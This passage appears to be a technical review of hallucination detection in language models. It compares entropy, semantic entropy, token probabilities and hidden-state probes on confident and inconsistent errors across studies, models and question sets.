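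Villani and colleagues say their score is comparable across models and tasks without resetting the threshold, but they report AUROCs for each model and set of questions separately, which doesn't test whether a single threshold works for all of them. The score ranks each answer's entropies against reference tokens, which puts different models on the same scale of 0 to 1. Answers with the same score can still have different chances of being wrong, because an answer can be in the top 10% for entropy whether the model is wrong 5% of the time or 80%.

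An entropy threshold can miss its target error rate even when the model stays the same. For target error rates between 5% and 30%, Phillips and colleagues set the highest threshold that met each target on one set of graded answers, then applied it to new questions of the same kind. For Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, the error rate among the answers that passed stayed well above the stricter targets. Too many wrong answers had low entropy, so tightening the threshold removed right answers as well as wrong ones. Adding a trained probe brought the error rate much closer to the targets.

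Sampling temperature also affects detection. When Pawar and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.5 to 1.2, the average AUROC of their trained detectors fell from 0.700 to 0.461 on ambiguous questions but rose from 0.634 to 0.706 on questions that require several facts.

Alansari and colleagues tested whether detectors trained in one language work in another, using six models of up to 14 billion parameters. Their detectors combined hidden states, attention and token probabilities, so the results don't show how well entropy works alone. A detector trained on English answers from Phi-4-mini had an AUROC of 0.78 on the same questions in Arabic, as good as one trained on Arabic answers. For SILMA, a model optimised for Arabic, the detector trained on English answers scored 0.43, which is worse than guessing, while the one trained on Arabic answers scored 0.79.

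Transfer between subjects within Arabic was equally uneven. Detectors trained on the Arabic version of TruthfulQA had AUROCs from 0.55 to 0.86 on HalluScore, a different set of Arabic questions. For four of the six models, they outperformed detectors trained on HalluScore itself, possibly because TruthfulQA provided cleaner examples. Across all these tests, features based on token probabilities were the least consistent, and hidden states were the most useful. Even the successful transfers between languages needed an adjustment, because the researchers rescaled each language's measurements separately.

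### Access to token probabilities

Anyone running an open model can read its full token probability distribution, and most small models in this literature are open. Commercial services decide how much to disclose. Villani and colleagues obtained token probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and three versions of GPT-4.1, but they note that some providers don't supply them.

Newer models can also give less access to token probabilities. In their September 2026 paper, Pawar and colleagues report that they requested the five most probable tokens at each position, but GPT-5.4 returned only one. These studies cover no commercial models from Anthropic or Google and no OpenAI model newer than GPT-5.4, so they only partly describe access at the end of 2026.

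Surprisal requires only the probability of the chosen token, while entropy also depends on the probabilities of the alternatives. On a set of finance and law questions, using three token probabilities instead of one raised the AUROC of Pawar and colleagues' simplest token-based detector from 0.621 to 0.721. The extra probabilities made little difference on other questions.

Users can estimate semantic entropy without token probabilities by sampling several answers, grouping them by meaning and counting how many fall into each group. This method works with any service that returns text, but it requires generating several answers to each question.

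## Fabricated answers given with high probability

A detector based on spread will miss a false answer if the model gives that answer nearly all the probability. This can happen in several ways.

A model may give a false answer high probability because it learned a falsehood. Many texts attribute "Let them eat cake" to Marie Antoinette, although historians have found no good evidence that she said it. A model asked for the source will probably name her with low entropy. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes the same problem in a system that looks up information only when a model's entropy is high. Fabrications generally had higher entropy than correct answers, but popular misquotations could have low entropy, in which case the system skipped the search that might have corrected them.

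The wording of a prompt can also make a model wrongly answer a question it can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), Mistral-Instruct correctly named Scholastic as the publisher of *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*. When the prompt included a paragraph about a school project, it instead answered "J.K. Rowling", with a first-token probability of 0.99.

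Sometimes an invented opening makes the rest of the answer predictable, as in "Alfred Russel Wallace", so entropy after the first fabricated token is a weak sign of the error. Fine-tuning can also make a guess more probable by teaching the model to choose from only a few answers when it is unsure, such as B and C.

### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

Simhi and colleagues wanted to rule out missing knowledge as the cause of confident errors. They tested base and instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the source of NQ-Open. After three example questions with answers, each model answered every question six times, once by choosing the most likely token at each step and five times by sampling at a temperature of 0.5. The researchers treated an answer as known only if the model gave it consistently and in the exact wording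 of the reference answer.

They then repeated the known questions after one of two preambles:

- In the child setting, the writer is working on a big school project and asks for help with the tricky parts.
- In the Alice-Bob setting, two students face a hard test. Bob, the weaker one, will answer the questions. He needs only half marks to pass, and the text advises guessing over leaving a blank. It also contains deliberate spelling mistakes.

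The researchers discarded 10% to 45% of the apparent errors because they might have been synonyms or near-spellings of the right answer. The models still got about 2% to 20% of the known questions wrong.

Three measures of certainty followed: the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the top two tokens, and semantic entropy over ten samples. For each measure, the threshold for calling an answer certain was

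T* = argmin_t [wrong answers with certainty above t + right answers with certainty below t].

Suppose four wrong answers have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, and four right ones have 0.45, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95. A threshold between 0.4 and 0.45 misclassifies only the wrong answer at 0.9, so 25% of the errors count as certain. Simhi and colleagues used equal numbers of right and wrong answers to set the threshold. If they had used the natural proportions, in which errors are rare, the threshold would have been lower and more errors would have counted as certain.

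Between 10% and 40% of the errors exceeded the certainty threshold. In the child setting on TriviaQA, about a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability above 0.5, and about a fifth of Mistral-Instruct's had one above 0.9. The certainty of Gemma 2 27B's errors was as high as that of Gemma 2 9B's, or slightly higher.

The confident errors also tended to recur. Of the TriviaQA questions on which Mistral-Instruct made a confident error after at least one of the two preambles, 36% had one after both. The overlap was 8% for equally large random sets of errors and 14% for the least confident errors.

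However, "certain" is too strong a word for some of these answers. In one of the paper's six examples, the first token of Gemma's answer had a probability of only 0.31, which means at least 1.69 bits of entropy. Its semantic entropy was zero, so most of that spread must have come from differences in wording.

Gemma's answer "species richness" may not be an error. The question asks what measures the number of different species in an area, and "species richness" is the usual term, but the reference answer is "biodiversity". Another answer marked wrong was Molly Parker, for the actress who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. She played that part in the 2018 remake. Six examples are too few to estimate how often this happened, but such cases would inflate the share of confident errors, because a model is likely to be confident in a right answer that the reference omits.

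### Sorting errors by certainty and knowledge

*HACK*, an October 2025 follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, sorts errors by whether the model could give the right answer and how certain it was of the wrong one.

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows the answer | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Model doesn't know it | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

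In the knowledge test, Llama 3.1 8B answered 66% of the TriviaQA questions correctly all six times, 31% never, and only 3% some of the time. The follow-up also used more ordinary prompts, including requests for accuracy. Depending on the prompt, model and question set, 4% to 14% of answers to known questions were wrong. When the prompt asked for "truthful and meticulously accurate" responses, Llama changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

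To check that the models really had the knowledge, the researchers changed selected parts of the hidden state while each model was answering:

E′ = E + α(F − H).

E is the original state, F and H are the average states for correct and wrong answers, and α sets the strength of the change. The change adds no facts about the particular question, so it should mainly help when the model already has the answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of errors on unknown ones. This difference supports the classification, although most errors of both kinds remained.

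On questions whose answers they knew, the models made between 9% and 43% of their errors with high certainty. This share was not always larger for instruction-tuned models. On Natural Questions, for example, it was 40% for base Mistral and 29% for Mistral-Instruct when certainty was measured by first-token probability. Each model had its own certainty threshold, so a tuned model could give its errors much higher probabilities without having a larger share of them above its threshold.

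Highly certain errors on known questions are probably a small part of all errors. With realistic prompts, Llama got about 5% of its known TriviaQA questions wrong, or 3.4% of all the questions. Another 31% were unknown to it, so roughly one error in ten was on a known question. If 9% to 43% of those errors were highly certain, they made up about 1% to 4% of all errors. Confident errors on unknown questions would add to that figure.

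The follow-up also compared ways of blocking confident errors on known questions. Prompts that asked the model to reflect on its answer worked worst. Certainty thresholds did well on errors in general but less well on these, and probes of the hidden state worked best. Raising the share of confident errors in a probe's training data to 65% improved on the existing methods by 1 to 5 percentage points.

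### What uncertainty measures are meant to catch

Defenders of uncertainty measures reply that the measures are meant to detect arbitrary errors, which change from sample to sample, like the three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai. Researchers call these errors confabulations. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes semantic entropy as a way to detect this subset of fabrications. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) calls such methods powerful for confabulations but intrinsically limited for systematic errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers of consistency-based detectors, including semantic entropy, had already acknowledged this limit.

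The reply describes the methods fairly, but their practical value depends on how common each kind of error is. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) measured this on FinQA, a set of questions that require calculations from company filings. Three instruction-tuned models answered about 6,100 questions each, reasoning step by step. Wang called an answer confident if eight more samples all agreed with it.

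Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, divided errors by their cause. They blocked the network's attention to the subject of each question and measured how much the output distribution changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, because the error then relied on something the model had learned about the subject. For example, a model may say Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often appear together. An unassociated error is closer to a blind guess, such as a birthplace for someone the model knows nothing about. Associated errors had low entropy, like correct answers, while unassociated errors had much higher entropy.

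| Study and type of error | Model | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, unanimous | Qwen3 8B | 62% |
| Wang, unanimous | Gemma 2 9B | 44% |
| Wang, unanimous | Llama 3.1 8B | 13% |
| Cheang and colleagues, associated | Llama 3 8B | 16% |
| Cheang and colleagues, associated | Mistral 7B | 14% |

Wang's shares range from 13% to 62% among models of nearly the same size, so they depend heavily on the choice of model. Wang sampled with a top-p of 0.8, and unanimous answers would probably have been rarer without that limit.

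The case for entropy as a warning is strongest for obscure subjects. For the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For the most viewed subjects, the figures were 34% and 14%, so associated errors made up about 29% of all errors, compared with about 1% for the obscure subjects. Entropy should be a better warning when a model has learned little about a subject than when it has learned a lot but gets a detail wrong.

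### Confident errors in small and large models

Tan and colleagues counted consistent errors in instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. They called an error consistent if 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all had the same meaning as the model's most likely answer. The low temperature makes such agreement more likely. If a model gives a one-token wrong answer a probability of 0.82 and a single rival 0.18 at a temperature of 1, it has about an even chance of repeating the wrong answer 15 times at 0.5.

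Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of a large model's errors. Suppose a small model makes 400 errors and a large one 200, with 80 consistent errors each. Consistent errors are then 20% of the small model's errors and 40% of the large model's, so a detector that relies on disagreement would miss a larger fraction of the large model's errors. This fits Yeom and colleagues' finding that wrong tokens become more probable in larger tuned models.

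Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, provides evidence that complicates this trend. Qwen3 models can answer directly or write out their reasoning first, using the same weights. Althoubi collected eight answers per problem and calculated the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers would match:

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)],

where n is the number of wrong answers and n_a is the number of times wrong answer a appears. If all eight answers are wrong, four of them are the same and the other four are all different, C is 12/56, or 0.21. The table gives the averages for three sets of mathematics problems, followed by two multiple-choice tests.

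| Questions | 8B, direct | 32B, direct | 8B, reasoning | 32B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.297 | 0.509 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.096 | 0.263 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.163 | 0.253 | 0.594 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.650 | 0.609 | 0.771 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.590 | 0.748 | 0.771 |

When answering directly, the smaller model made more consistent errors than the larger one on all five sets, the opposite of what one would expect from Tan and colleagues' trend. The differences are mostly small, and the two models were wrong on different problems. When the models reasoned before answering, the effect of size was mixed.

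Turning reasoning on made wrong answers more alike in all ten comparisons, and in all nine that Althoubi could restrict to problems both modes got wrong at least twice. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a higher answer probability predicted a correct answer with reasoning off but an error with reasoning on. A probability threshold set for direct answers could therefore flag correct answers and miss errors when a user turns reasoning on.

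### Looking for confident errors in the hidden state

The network's internal activity might still indicate an error when the output distribution does not. Tan and colleagues compared detectors on equal numbers of consistent and inconsistent errors. The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Detector | Consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.63 | 0.82 |
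| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| SciQ probe plus a second model | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on the consistent errors because the researchers selected errors whose samples agreed. The probes also did worse on these errors but remained useful. For the last row, a second model read the question and answer, and a probe of its hidden state contributed to the score. This works because models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a consistent error.

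Wang's results on financial questions were similar. Among unanimous FinQA answers, probes had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.62 for the best single signal from the output. In a pilot test, a probe of a network with random weights still scored about 0.63 by picking up surface features of the text, so part of the probes' success may have nothing to do with knowledge. Even so, probes could help people decide which answers to check. If reviewers checked the 20% of Qwen3 8B's answers that the probe rated most suspect, they would find 40% of the model's confident errors. If they instead chose answers by asking the model whether each was true, they would find 23%.

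Cheang and colleagues are more pessimistic. Their probes had AUROCs of only 0.57 to 0.69 on associated errors, compared with 0.81 to 0.93 on unassociated ones. Token probability scored 0.46 to 0.49 on associated errors, no better than guessing. They conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, which it does in both associated errors and correct answers. Tan and colleagues' consistent errors may have been easier to detect because they could include repeated guesses that involved little recall.

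Probes also transfer poorly between tasks. Training on FinQA and testing on a similar set of financial questions, or the reverse, lowered Wang's AUROCs by 0.07 to 0.16. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on different tasks had little in common, and that combining several didn't solve the transfer problem. The probes in *HACK* transferred between prompts, but the underlying questions came from the same set.

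Hidden states may add little when a detector already makes full use of the output. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) added hidden states to a detector that used the question, the answer's text, token scores and agreement between samples, and tested it on cybersecurity questions with Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. When the models had to recall catalogue codes for attack techniques and software weaknesses, hidden states raised AUROC by at most 0.004, but there was little room for improvement because the codes alone gave an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen. On multiple-choice questions, hidden states raised AUROC for Llama by 0.039 once the output-based detector had the full response.

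Those gains cover all errors, including many that can already be detected from the output. Among Wang's unanimous FinQA answers, the probe's AUROC was 0.11 to 0.16 higher than that of a detector trained on token probabilities and the model's judgement of its own answer. That detector didn't use the answer's text, so a stronger output-based one might narrow the gap.
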